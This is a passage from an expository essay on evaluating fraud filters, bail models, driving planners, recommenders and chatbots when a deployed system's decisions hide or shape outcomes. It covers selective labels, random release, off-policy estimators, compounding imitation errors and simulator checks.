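The catch rate is more uncertain than the gain because it also depends on the 260. If none of the 260 were fraud and all of the 40 were, the candidate would have caught 48 of 100 frauds. If all of the 260 were fraud and none of the 40 were, it would have caught 308 of 320. The known outcomes are therefore compatible with any catch rate from 48% to 96%, so an evaluator who only needs to choose between two filters should probably report only the gain.

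### What lenient judges reveal

The best-known study of this problem is about bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only defendants who are released can miss their court date. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) proposed *contraction*, a method for comparing a model with human decision-makers that relies on some of them being more lenient than others. They tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

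Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the idea to New York City. Their working data covered 554,689 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear, the only risk New York law lets judges consider. The model reached an AUC of 0.707 on the released defendants in a held-out fifth of the data.

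Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this AUC doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions. That depends on how the model compares with the judges on the cases where they differ. Even an excellent model couldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, but a weak one could help judges who released people at random.

Contraction makes that comparison without guessing missing outcomes. Which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whom have a recorded outcome. They removed defendants in order of the model's predicted risk, highest first, until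 the release rate matched that of the stricter judges, and counted the missed court dates among the rest.

The stricter judges' extra detentions had cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the same number of extra people in order of the model's predicted risk would have cut them by 20.1%. Following the model's ranking could also have achieved the 9.9% cut by raising the detention rate by 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. The judges had released some defendants with high predicted risk and jailed others with lower predicted risk. Across the city, judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

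The comparison would be unfair if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger that isn't in the file, since the model's results would then benefit from their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. If those judges had this skill, the second model would predict too few missed court dates among the people whom stricter judges released. Its predictions were about right at every level of risk. This is good evidence against the worry, though *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) still classes contraction as a heuristic.

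A payment company can use contraction if people make some of its decisions. If a rota assigns suspicious payments to analysts for review, the payments that the most lenient analyst approves correspond to the lenient judges' releases. But contraction can only test a model that is stricter than the most lenient decision-maker. It covers the 80 payments that only the candidate would block, but the company already knows their outcomes. For the 40 that only the incumbent blocks, it helps only if some analyst would have approved them.

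Kleinberg and colleagues also lacked some outcomes when they asked what would happen if the model made all the decisions, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed. They filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. The model would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. It could instead have jailed 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

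These figures depend on the assumption that jailed and released defendants with the same file carry the same risk. The study gives a hypothetical counterexample in which judges never release young men with a certain gang tattoo, and the tattoo isn't in the data. Because the young men who were released behaved well, the model predicts that the jailed ones would have too.

The researchers then checked how much such hidden knowledge could weaken their estimates. At each level of predicted risk, they trusted the prediction for as large a share of defendants as the most lenient judges release, because the people those judges release have recorded outcomes, which the predictions fit. They assumed that everyone else would fail to appear. The reduction in missed court dates then shrinks to 58.3% of the original estimate, or about 14%, and the reduction in jailing to about 19%. The gain remains mainly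 because most of it comes from jailing risky people whom the judges had released, and their outcomes are on record. Both estimates still assume that judges would always follow the model, which the researchers say only a live pilot could establish.

### Letting some blocked payments through

Unlike a court, a payment company can let through a known random share of the payments it would otherwise block and see what happens to them. This *random release* gives the company a sample of the missing outcomes, which replaces an assumption about them.

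Suppose the invented company releases 10% of everything the incumbent blocks, for 30 days. The incumbent alone blocks 1,200 payments in that time, so about 120 of them go through. About 36 of these turn out to be fraud, or 30%, which implies 12 frauds among the 40 payments that the incumbent alone blocks each day. The standard error of a share estimated from 120 cases is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 120), or 4.2 percentage points, which is about 1.7 frauds on 40 payments a day. The candidate's gain is therefore 36 a day, with a standard error of 1.7. Before the release, the company knew only that the gain was between 8 and 48.

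Releasing blocked payments lets through a lot of fraud. The incumbent blocks 300 payments a day, so the company releases 30, and 24 of them are fraudulent. Over the month, that adds up to 720 frauds it would otherwise have stopped. If the average fraud is £100, the company loses £72,000 to obtain one number.

Most of that money buys very little, because most of the released payments are ones that both filters would have blocked. The company can do better with graded release rates, which means releasing more of the payments whose outcomes matter to the comparison and fewer of the rest:

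| Release rule, over 30 days | Payments released | Frauds let through | Standard error of the daily gain | Standard error of the catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of everything the incumbent blocks | 900 | 720 | 1.7 frauds | 0.5 points |
| 10% of the disputed payments, 1% of the others | 198 | 104 | 1.7 frauds | 0.6 points |
| 10% of the disputed payments only | 120 | 36 | 1.7 frauds | No estimate |

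The graded rule in the middle row lets through 616 fewer frauds than the uniform one and is almost as precise. If the company only wants to know which filter is better, it can stop at 36 frauds.

If the company releases disputed payments at a higher rate, the candidate's verdict affects which payments go through, so strictly speaking the candidate is no longer in shadow mode. To avoid this, the company can set the rates by something else, such as the incumbent's risk score, on the assumption that the filters mostly disagree about payments near the incumbent's threshold. If that assumption is wrong, the company will save less.

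The release rate can also depend on the payment amount. Survey statisticians sample each group at a rate proportional to the spread of its outcomes divided by the square root of the cost per case. A £400 payment costs four times as much to release as an equally suspicious £100 payment. If the company counts frauds by number, the two payments have the same spread, so the £400 payment should be released at half the rate. If it counts frauds by value, the £400 payment also has four times the spread, so it should be released at twice the rate. Releasing more of the large payments is uncomfortable but correct, because a few of them largely determine the estimate of fraud by value.

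The company has to release payments at random, because an analyst who picks the ones that look harmless produces another set of selective labels. It also has to record each payment's release rate at the time and wait long enough for customers to notice and report fraud. If it makes a new random draw for every attempt, a thief who tries the same card ten times at a 10% release rate has a 65% chance of getting at least one payment through. Drawing once per card prevents this, but the analysis can then no longer treat attempts on the same card as independent.

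Random release corrects the shadow score but doesn't help measure the feedback gap, because the released payments still come from people who are dealing with the incumbent.

### Estimating from unequal chances

When release rates differ, the evaluator can't simply average the outcomes she observes. A fraud released at a rate of 1% represents about 100 blocked frauds, while one released at 10% represents about ten. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how one decision rule would have performed, using cases that another rule decided. For single decisions, it has two basic estimators and a combination of them.

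It helps to count the frauds that the candidate would miss, because missed frauds do their damage only when a payment goes through. For each payment i, let:

- cᵢ be 1 if the candidate would let it through, and 0 if not
- sᵢ be 1 if the live system did let it through, and 0 if not
- pᵢ be the probability with which the live system lets such a payment through
- yᵢ be 1 if the payment is fraudulent, and 0 if not.

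For a payment that went through, pᵢ is the *propensity*, the recorded probability of the action that the live system took. Under the uniform release rule, it is 1 for payments that the incumbent approves and 0.1 for those it would block.

**Inverse-propensity weighting** divides each observed fraud by its chance of being observed:

missed frauds ≈ Σ cᵢ sᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Over 30 days, about 360 frauds get past both filters, and each counts once. Another 36 come from the released disputed payments, and each counts ten times. The total is 720, or 24 a day. The incumbent misses 60 frauds a day when it releases nothing, so the estimated gain is 36 a day, which is correct.

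The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and never zero where the candidate would let a payment through. It doesn't require a model of what fraud looks like. But it can be very noisy when some propensities are tiny. At a release rate of 0.1%, a single fraud adds 1,000 to the total, so the estimate depends heavily on whether that fraud turned up this month or next. Some analysts cap the weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate.

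**A predicted-outcome model** avoids weights altogether. The evaluator trains a model m(x) on payments that went through, to predict the probability of fraud from a payment's recorded features x. She then adds up its predictions for everything the candidate would let through:

missed frauds ≈ Σ cᵢ m(xᵢ)

This is close to how Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the jailed defendants' outcomes. It gives steady estimates and works even without random release, but it assumes that the model predicts accurately for payments unlike those it was trained on. Suppose the model was trained on approved payments, where fraud is rare, and predicts a 10% chance of fraud for each of the 40 disputed payments when the true rate is 30%. The evaluator then counts 4 expected frauds and reports a gain of 44. More data from approved payments would make her more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

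**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the model's prediction and uses the released payments to correct it:

missed frauds ≈ Σ cᵢ [ m(xᵢ) + sᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) / pᵢ ]

For the 1,200 disputed payments in a month, the bad model predicts 120 frauds. Among the 120 payments the company released, it predicts 12 frauds, but 36 are actually fraudulent. The model undercounts by 24 on a tenth of the payments, so the formula adds 240 to the predicted 120 and gets 360, or 12 a day.

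The estimator is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the propensities or the model's predictions are right. With random release, the company sets the propensities itself, so the model can't introduce a bias, and a good one reduces the noise. In this example, plain weighting estimates the 12 daily frauds with a standard error of about 2.0. The doubly robust version lowers the standard error to about 1.8 with the bad model and about 1.7 with a model that gets the 30% average right. A model that could distinguish the disputed frauds from the disputed honest payments would lower it further. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* takes a related approach to lending, using a model to predict unseen repayments and accounting separately for the bias those predictions introduce.

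Without random release, the evaluator also has to estimate the propensities, meaning how often a judge releases, or a doctor treats, people with a given file. The estimate is useful only if nothing outside the file affects both the decision and the outcome. The gang tattoo breaks this condition. It biases both the estimated propensities and the predictions, and the doubly robust estimator is reliable only if at least one of them is correct. Joshi and colleagues want medical researchers to use off-policy evaluation more, but add that these researchers have to check how far the result depends on assumptions that may not hold.

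### When the incumbent never takes the candidate's action

Weighting always requires *overlap*, which means the live system must have had some chance of taking the action the candidate would take in each case. An ordinary fraud filter has no overlap on the 40 disputed payments, because it applies fixed rules and always blocks them.

The software may not raise an error. Since no disputed payment ever goes through, sᵢ is zero for all of them, and a program that adds up only the observed payments never tries to divide by zero. It reports that the candidate would miss 12 frauds a day and that the gain is 48, the same answer as leaving the 40 out by hand. The doubly robust formula does a little better because it uses the model's prediction for these payments. With the bad model, it gives a gain of 44.

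An evaluator can detect this problem by counting the cases where the two systems disagree and the live system had little or no chance of taking the candidate's action. If there are many, no estimator will fix the problem, and she needs to either release some cases at random or report bounds.

Human decisions can also lack overlap, even when the decision-makers differ in leniency. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing lenient judges with strict ones can't show how those defendants would have behaved if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the agreement as evidence and filling in a bad outcome for cases that many decision-makers consistently reject. This is reasonable if they agree because they know something about the outcome, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, a model scores better for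 repeating it.

### When random release is unethical

Nobody should withhold a treatment that doctors think a patient needs just to complete a data set. But whether a random release does harm depends on which action reveals the outcome. For heart disease, that action is an extra echocardiogram, which a hospital could offer to a random sample of patients who wouldn't normally get one, at some expense and with little danger. For fraud, the company can refund the victims. The choice is hard when learning the outcome means leaving someone exposed to serious harm.

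Bounds need no release. For the disputed payments they run from 8 to 48 extra frauds stopped, and an evaluator can narrow them by stating how wrong she thinks her model could be. Kleinberg and colleagues did this by multiplying the predicted risk by a factor, α. If the model predicts 4 frauds among the 40 disputed payments, α = 3 gives 12, the true number, and α = 5 gives 20, for a gain of 28. If the company would launch for a gain of at least 20 a day, the gain falls short only when the fraud rate among the disputed payments is more than seven times what the model predicts. A fraud team can usefully debate whether that is plausible, which is hard to do with only a standard error.

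Differences in leniency between judges can also narrow bounds. In New York, judges jailed 26.4% of defendants, and 11.3% of all defendants were released and then failed to appear. If judges had released everyone, between 11.3% and 37.7% would have failed to appear. The most lenient fifth of judges jailed only 17.1% of much the same population, so using their cases alone cuts the width of the range from 26.4 percentage points to 17.1. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes work that uses this kind of variation to bound a risk score's predictive performance without assuming that the file contains everything the judge saw.

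Another way around the hidden-information problem is to find a variable that the decision-maker didn't act on. *Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* requires a variable that is related to the outcome but, among cases with the same recorded features and outcome, unrelated to the decision. Its example is a job applicant's age, which may be related to performance but shouldn't affect hiring. For a payment, a later report that thieves had stolen a batch of card numbers might work, since the filter couldn't have known about it. Such reports wouldn't qualify if customers sent them because the filter had blocked their payments. Like the assumption it replaces, this one is hard to test, so the method is most useful where someone understands the decision process well.

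In some medical settings, the assumptions behind weighting and imputation are hard to defend. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions hide some of the outcomes. Those decisions depend on the same judgments about prognosis that the model is supposed to support, and possibly on things that doctors notice at the bedside and never write down. The paper therefore scores the model in the usual way only for patients whose outcomes are certain. For the others, it compares the model's forecasts with experts' estimates of what would probably have happened.

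A model can agree with doctors by sharing their mistakes, so it is safer to report scores based on doctors' judgments separately from scores based on observed outcomes. The former measure agreement and the latter measure accuracy. If the candidate model does better only on the cases scored by doctors' judgments, the hospital knows that its doctors like the model's answers but not whether those answers are right.

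## Testing systems whose decisions change what they see next

The estimators for missing outcomes treat every payment as a separate case, which works when a decision affects only its own outcome. But in some systems, a candidate's own decisions produce most of its later inputs. A self-driving car makes several decisions a second, and each one moves the car to the place where it makes the next. A chatbot's reply prompts the user's next message, and a music app's list determines which songs people can click on.

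Suppose a driving model runs in shadow mode while a human drives. The model receives each camera image and proposes a steering angle. In one bend, it proposes an angle slightly too far left, but the human steers correctly, so the next image is still taken from the middle of the lane. After launch, the same error would move the car left, and the next image would show a view that recordings of competent driving rarely contain. The model may handle that view worse and drift further.

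A shadow run therefore scores the candidate only in situations that the incumbent led to. This can also count against the candidate. If it keeps a longer distance from the car in front, it would face fewer emergencies after launch, but in shadow mode it is scored on all of the incumbent's.

### How one mistake leads to more

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert from recordings, and the expert plays the part of the incumbent. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's at any one step, measured in situations the expert led to. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The argument then runs as follows:

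1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would be in, so its chance of going wrong is the measured ε.
2. The chance that it has gone wrong somewhere in the first t steps is at most tε.
3. In the worst case, every step after a mistake costs 1, so the extra cost at step t is at most tε.
4. Adding this up over all T steps gives εT(T + 1)/2.

The possible damage therefore grows with the square of the run's length, but estimating it from a shadow score assumes that it grows linearly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound as εT². It is about twice as large because it allows for mistakes that cluster at the start of a run, when the most time remains for damage to build up.

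In an invented example, each run has 100 steps. The incumbent errs on 0.2% of steps and recovers at once, so it averages 0.2 bad steps per run. The candidate errs on 0.1% of steps along the incumbent's path, but it never recovers from an error. The shadow run predicts that the candidate will average 0.1 bad steps per run, half as many as the incumbent.

To find the true figure, one can use a sum from Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying the two and adding over all t gives:

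expected bad steps = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this comes to 4.9. The candidate that looked twice as good as the incumbent is about 24 times worse, and the error in the forecast grows with the length of the run:

| Steps per run | Incumbent, live | Candidate, predicted from shadow | Candidate, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
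| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 368 |

A few live runs might not reveal the problem either. At 100 steps, about 90% of the candidate's runs contain no mistakes, and the rest contain about 51 bad steps each. There is about a 37% chance that all ten trial runs in a set of ten would be free of mistakes.

The worst case is a candidate that never recovers. For less severe cases, Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the error rate in situations that the candidate itself reaches. In the example, an expert could recover at once, so u is 1. But the candidate's error rate on its own path is 4.9%, not 0.1%, so the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.049, which is 4.9 again. The 4.9% rate cannot be estimated from the shadow log, which contains only the 0.1%.

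Recovering from mistakes matters more here than accuracy. If each of the candidate's mistakes caused two bad steps instead of making every remaining step bad, the candidate would have about 0.2 bad steps per run and tie with the incumbent.

The εT² bound quickly becomes useless to an evaluator, even though a shadow log shows how often the two systems disagree. Rajaraman and colleagues write the bound as the smaller of T and εT². With 100 steps, the two are equal once the systems disagree 1% of the time, and the bound then does not rule out an error at every step. They also prove that without further assumptions, no method of learning from an expert can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert questions while learning. Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action reduces the growth by a factor of at least √T when the expert always acts the same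 way in the same situation. Their theorems are about learning rather than testing, but a good simulator gives an evaluator the same knowledge of the environment.

Whether a small error in an action grows or dies out depends on the situation. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, a 2026 study of robot control, trained a predictor to tell which would happen from camera images and the robot's own position readings. Its AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 across the data sets with enough examples. It was much worse at predicting how fast the error would grow, and on one task it did no better than always guessing the median. It may still be good enough to pick out moments in a shadow log that are worth testing more closely.

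### What happens when the models drive

Driving researchers can test the same model on recorded data (open-loop) and while it steers (closed-loop), so they have the clearest evidence on how far the two scores differ. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to copy an automated expert's steering in CARLA, a driving simulator. They measured each model's squared steering error on recorded trips, then let it steer through a town that wasn't in its training data. They tested the models at several stages of training, and among the half with the better predictions, the correlation between steering error and the share of successful trips had an absolute value of only 0.39.

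Two of the driving models had similar average prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One terrible decision at a junction hardly changes an error averaged over thousands of images.

Codevilla and colleagues got a better forecast by changing the recordings. The correlation rose to 0.54 when they used trips in which they had disturbed the controls so that the expert had to recover. It reached 0.77 with images from two sideways-facing cameras as well as the front one. Changing the error formula while keeping the original recordings gave a correlation of at most 0.65. These results fit the theory, because the new recordings included views from off the expert's path.

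Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the two kinds of test could favour opposite designs. They tested planners (programs that choose a car's path) on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score measures safety, progress and comfort when the planner controls the car for 15 seconds and the simulated traffic reacts. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

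| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network that sees only its own motion and the centre line of its route | 86 | 54 |
| Old formula for following the car in front | 38 | 77 |
| Extended version of that formula | 42 | 92 |
| Extended version with a neural network adjusting its long-range plan | 84 | 92 |

The small network has the best open-loop score in the study, although it receives no information about other vehicles. In closed loop, it extrapolates its own small errors and can end up off the road.

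Between the last two rows, the open-loop score doubles, but the car drives the same way. The added network changes only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses.

Feedback can't explain that, since the driving didn't change. Some of the disagreement comes from scoring planners on how closely they match a human driver, which penalises a planner for safely choosing another lane. An evaluator who sees a poor correlation should therefore check the measure before blaming the missing feedback.

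More recent work suggests that a better measure recovers a lot. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems that researchers had tested in both ways. The open-loop test NAVSIM plays out each planned path for four seconds and checks whether the car hits anything, leaves the road or fails to make progress. For eight systems, the rank correlation between this score and closed-loop driving in another benchmark, Bench2Drive, was 0.90. For plain distance from the human's path, they report −0.36 across seven systems. (The seven pairs they print actually give about −0.14, but with so few systems neither figure differs reliably from zero.)

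The 0.90 also warrants some caution because the eight systems use different networks, sensors and training data, and the same system's closed-loop score varies by about 5 points from run to run. The largest disagreement was over SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight and ranked third in open loop but only fifth in closed loop. This may be because Bench2Drive multiplies a car's score by 0.7 when it drives too slowly, while NAVSIM has no equivalent penalty.

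Wang and colleagues suggest that the effects of driving slowly also build up. Driving slightly too slowly for four seconds lowers one part of the NAVSIM score by about 2%. Over a whole route, the same slowness may make the car miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind schedule and run out of time. They offer this as a possible mechanism and haven't tested it. Another problem is that NAVSIM replays recorded traffic, so a driver whom the planner cuts off carries on exactly as in the recording.

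*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a 2025 technical report from Waymo, the self-driving company, provides evidence on the other side. When researchers enlarged a single model design and trained it with more computing power, its open-loop results improved steadily and its closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve, so the open-loop score was a good proxy. Wang and colleagues point out that this relationship does not hold between different designs. A company choosing between two sizes of the same model can therefore put more trust in a shadow score than a company replacing a set of rules with a neural network.

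A misleading open-loop measurement can still be useful once it is calibrated against closed-loop results. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, a 2026 study of robot policies, measured how strongly each policy's actions shifted when its position readings were slightly wrong. The policy that shifted least looked the most robust in open loop, but it was the most fragile when it controlled the robot. Across 16 policies of one type on one task, the more sensitive policies tended to succeed more often (rank correlation 0.93). A curve fitted to other policies' closed-loop results could therefore predict a new policy's success from its open-loop sensitivity, without running it. The researchers claim this only for that type of policy and that task.

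### Songs and conversations

A recommender changes its own data more slowly than a car does. People can only click on what they see, so a song at the top of the list collects more clicks, and the system may treat those clicks as evidence that the song belongs there.

Suppose people like two songs equally and click on each 10% of the times they see it. The incumbent gives song A 52% of the exposure and song B 48%. The candidate rewards success a bit too strongly, setting each song's weekly exposure in proportion to the square of its clicks the week before.

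In shadow mode, the clicks arrive in the ratio 52 to 48 every week because the incumbent still decides what people see. Squaring them gives 54 to 46. The candidate makes this harmless recommendation in the first week and would make the same one after a year. After launch, it learns from clicks on its own lists:

| Week after launch | Song A's share of exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 65% |
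| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 6 | 99% |

Song B has almost vanished, though people like it just as much. The click rate stays at 10% because people click both songs at that rate. An evaluator who measures only clicks would find a feedback gap of zero and miss the collapse in Song B's exposure. She needs to include exposure in the claim, for example as the share of plays that go to the most popular 1% of songs, and test the candidate over several rounds in which it learns from its own lists.

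In a conversation, a single reply can change what the system sees next. Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot, "I can't see my payment." The incumbent asks which account she means, and she answers, "The joint one." The candidate in shadow mode would have immediately explained that transfers can take a day. The customer might then have thanked it and left, or become angry because she had already waited three days, but she would not have written "The joint one."

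The evaluator must now decide what the candidate sees at the second turn. If she shows it the incumbent's question and the customer's real answer, the conversation makes sense, but the incumbent has steered it. If she inserts the candidate's own first reply instead, the customer's next message no longer fits. The first option is usually better, as long as she reports the result as a score for single replies. OpenAI's replay of recorded conversations, discussed later among the forecasts, has the same problem.

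The problem grows with every turn. If each of the candidate's replies had a 30% chance of leading to a meaningfully different next message, only 17% of conversations would still match the recorded conversation after five replies. Support conversations that go badly also tend to be long, so the log is least informative about customers with bad experiences, who should concern a bank most.

Errors in a conversation can also compound in the strict sense. Ross and colleagues cite a result by Kääriäinen about a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time. During testing, the program receives the correct previous item at each step, much as a chatbot in a shadow run receives the incumbent's previous replies. In use, the program has to build on its own output. An error rate of 0.1% in the test can then lead to 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items instead of 0.1. The example is constructed, not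 measured on a real chatbot, which may notice a mistake when the customer objects.

### Simulators, disturbed starts and simulated users

The direct remedy is to test the candidate somewhere safe where its decisions determine its next input. Not all tests called simulations do this. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a driving benchmark, distinguishes open-loop tests from two kinds of closed-loop test. In both kinds, the candidate moves its own car, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements in a non-reactive test and respond to the candidate's car in a reactive one.

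Both recorded and reactive traffic can be unrealistic. Recorded vehicles may drive into a car that has stopped where the original driver didn't. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which collisions and other problems of this kind caused the vast majority of interventions. Dauner and colleagues call nuPlan's recorded traffic too aggressive because of such behavior, and its reactive traffic unrealistically passive. Objects can also appear abruptly in front of a planner that gets ahead of where the human driver had been.

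A simulator may also favour candidates that share its assumptions. In nuPlan's reactive tests, the other cars use a version of the car-following formula that scored 77. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) acknowledges that this may give the formula an unfair advantage. But in Dauner and colleagues' results, the formula still scores 76 when the other cars just replay their recorded movements, so the advantage is probably not the main reason it does well.

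A full simulation is expensive, and a cheaper alternative is to start the candidate from disturbed states. The evaluator takes a logged situation, moves the car half a metre to the side or changes its speed, and checks whether the candidate recovers. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, turned this idea into a test with two stages:

1. The planner sees a real recorded image and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation plays out the plan, scores it and records where the car ends up.
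2. The planner then plans again from several artificial views, which a rendering program has created in advance from positions around the place the human reached. Views close to where the planner's own car ended up count most.

The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. Since the views already exist, all the tests can run in parallel. An average scenario needs 13 runs of the planner, compared with 80 for eight seconds of ordinary closed-loop simulation.

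Cao and colleagues compared this score with full closed-loop results for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, and it stayed above 0.85 when they kept only a quarter of the artificial views. The improvement over a single-stage version was modest, since that version already reached 0.83 by using a measure based on safety and progress.

When a planner trained on real images scored lower in the second stage, most of the drop came from the situations it faced and little from the artificial images looking odd. The planner scored 62.3 on the original views, 61.0 on artificial copies of the same views, and 44.2 from the disturbed positions.

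Disturbed starts are also limited by the choice of disturbances. Cao and colleagues placed their starts within two metres to either side of the human's path, which covers ordinary drift but not a wrong turn into another street. The second stage ends after four seconds, so it would probably miss SafeDrive's trouble with slow driving. All 83 comparisons are between one simulation and another, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts how a car performs on a real road.

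These tests range from open-loop to closed-loop, and a benchmark's name doesn't show where it falls on that scale. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop and the second, which uses Cao and colleagues' method, as a step towards closed-loop. It counts Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop, along with AlpaSim, which generates photorealistic camera images as the car moves. Interpreting a NAVSIM score therefore requires knowing which version produced it.

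For a chatbot, the equivalent of simulated traffic is a simulated user, typically another language model with instructions such as "you are a customer whose payment is missing". The simulated user answers each of the candidate's replies, so what the candidate says affects its next input. The evaluator can run thousands of these conversations overnight without involving real users.

But the simulated customer may be too easy to deal with. Real customers forget to mention important details, misread instructions, change the subject and give up. A model given a tidy description of the problem may explain it clearly in its first message. The warning from nuPlan probably applies here too. If the simulated customer and the candidate come from the same family of models, they may communicate better with each other than either would with a person. Running the test with simulated customers built from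 different models would show how much this affects the result.

### Reweighting whole sequences

If the incumbent's actions are partly random, an evaluator can try to do without a simulator by extending inverse-propensity weighting from single decisions to whole sequences. She keeps the records in which the incumbent took the candidate's action at every step, and divides each outcome by the product of the propensities.

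This is right on average under the same conditions as for single decisions. It also accounts for feedback within the sequence, because the records she keeps show what happened after the candidate's choices. But matching records become rare as sequences get longer. If the incumbent takes the candidate's action 90% of the time at each step, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of 50-step records match throughout.

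| Chance of a match at each step | 10-step records that match | 50-step records that match | 100-step records that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

If the deployed and candidate systems have a 90% chance of agreeing at each step, they will agree at every step in about 52 of 10,000 records that are 50 steps long. The evaluator can use only those 52, and each represents about 194 records. If the candidate fails in a tenth of them, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 4 percentage points. One more failure would raise the estimate by about 2 points.

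She can improve on this by weighting each outcome only by the decisions that came before it. The weight on an outcome at step 5 then doesn't depend on whether the actions matched at step 40. This helps with early outcomes, but by the last step the problem is as bad as before, and much of the damage from compounding errors comes late. The method is therefore most useful for short sequences or for a candidate that rarely departs from the incumbent.

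The matches also have to come from decisions the incumbent made at random, with the randomness recorded. If the incumbent follows fixed rules, the 0.5% of records that match are just the cases where the two systems agree. Those are probably the easy cases, and scoring the candidate on them would not show what happens where the systems differ.

### Checking the simulator against the incumbent

A simulator should reproduce the incumbent's known live results before anyone trusts its forecast for the candidate. The evaluator runs the incumbent in the simulator and compares the outcome with the real log. If the two disagree, the simulator is wrong by roughly the size of the difference.

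Dauner and colleagues provide a rough example. They replayed the human drivers' own paths in nuPlan, which scored 94 out of 100 when the other traffic repeated its recorded movements and 80 when it reacted. The replay lost 6 points in the first test partly because the simulated controller sometimes drifts off the path it should follow. In the second test, the simulated cars behave differently from the real ones, and a replayed human can't respond to them. The best planners scored 92 in the reactive test, but this doesn't show that they drive better than people. A software incumbent allows a fairer check than a replay because it can respond to the simulated traffic.

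Suppose a bank's live chatbot resolves 70% of conversations with real customers and 85% with simulated ones, while the candidate resolves 88% with simulated customers. Subtracting the live chatbot's 15-point gap from the candidate's rate gives a forecast of 73%, which assumes that simulation raises both systems' rates equally. If the candidate writes long answers that only a simulated customer would read to the end, its real rate could be below 70%.

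It is safer to repair the simulator until it reproduces the incumbent's 70% with an error well below the candidate's 3-point lead. Matching one average isn't enough, because an evaluator can always adjust the simulated customers' patience until the number is right. She should also compare the length of conversations, the share of customers who give up and the results for each type of problem, using weeks of data she didn't use to tune the simulator.

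*How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, a 2026 study of learned simulators, examined programs that choose actions by predicting their consequences. In one setting, halving the strength of the simulator's response increased its error in predicting five steps ahead, yet the planner that relied on it succeeded more often. Success rates still differed between versions with similar prediction errors. The study concerns planning with a simulator rather than testing with one, but it is a reason to compare final outcomes as well as the accuracy of each predicted step.

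A simulator can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the candidate. Schmitt's result about passive data applies here too, so the bank's simulated customers may react realistically to the short replies the incumbent writes but unrealistically to long ones.

The best additional check is to simulate a second system with known live results, such as the version the incumbent replaced. If the old chatbot resolved 64% of conversations and the current one resolves 70%, the simulator should reproduce both rates and the 6-point difference, provided that customers' problems were similar in both periods. If the incumbent sometimes chooses its replies at random, the evaluator can also compare how real and simulated customers react to its less common replies. She should pay most attention to replies that resemble the candidate's, because the simulator has to get customers' reactions to those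 right.

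## Testing systems that people try to evade

Unlike the bank's simulated customers, who have nothing to gain from fooling the chatbot, thieves and spammers gain a lot from fooling fraud and spam filters. The attackers recorded in a shadow log may have spent years learning what the incumbent lets through, but they have had no reason yet to study the candidate.

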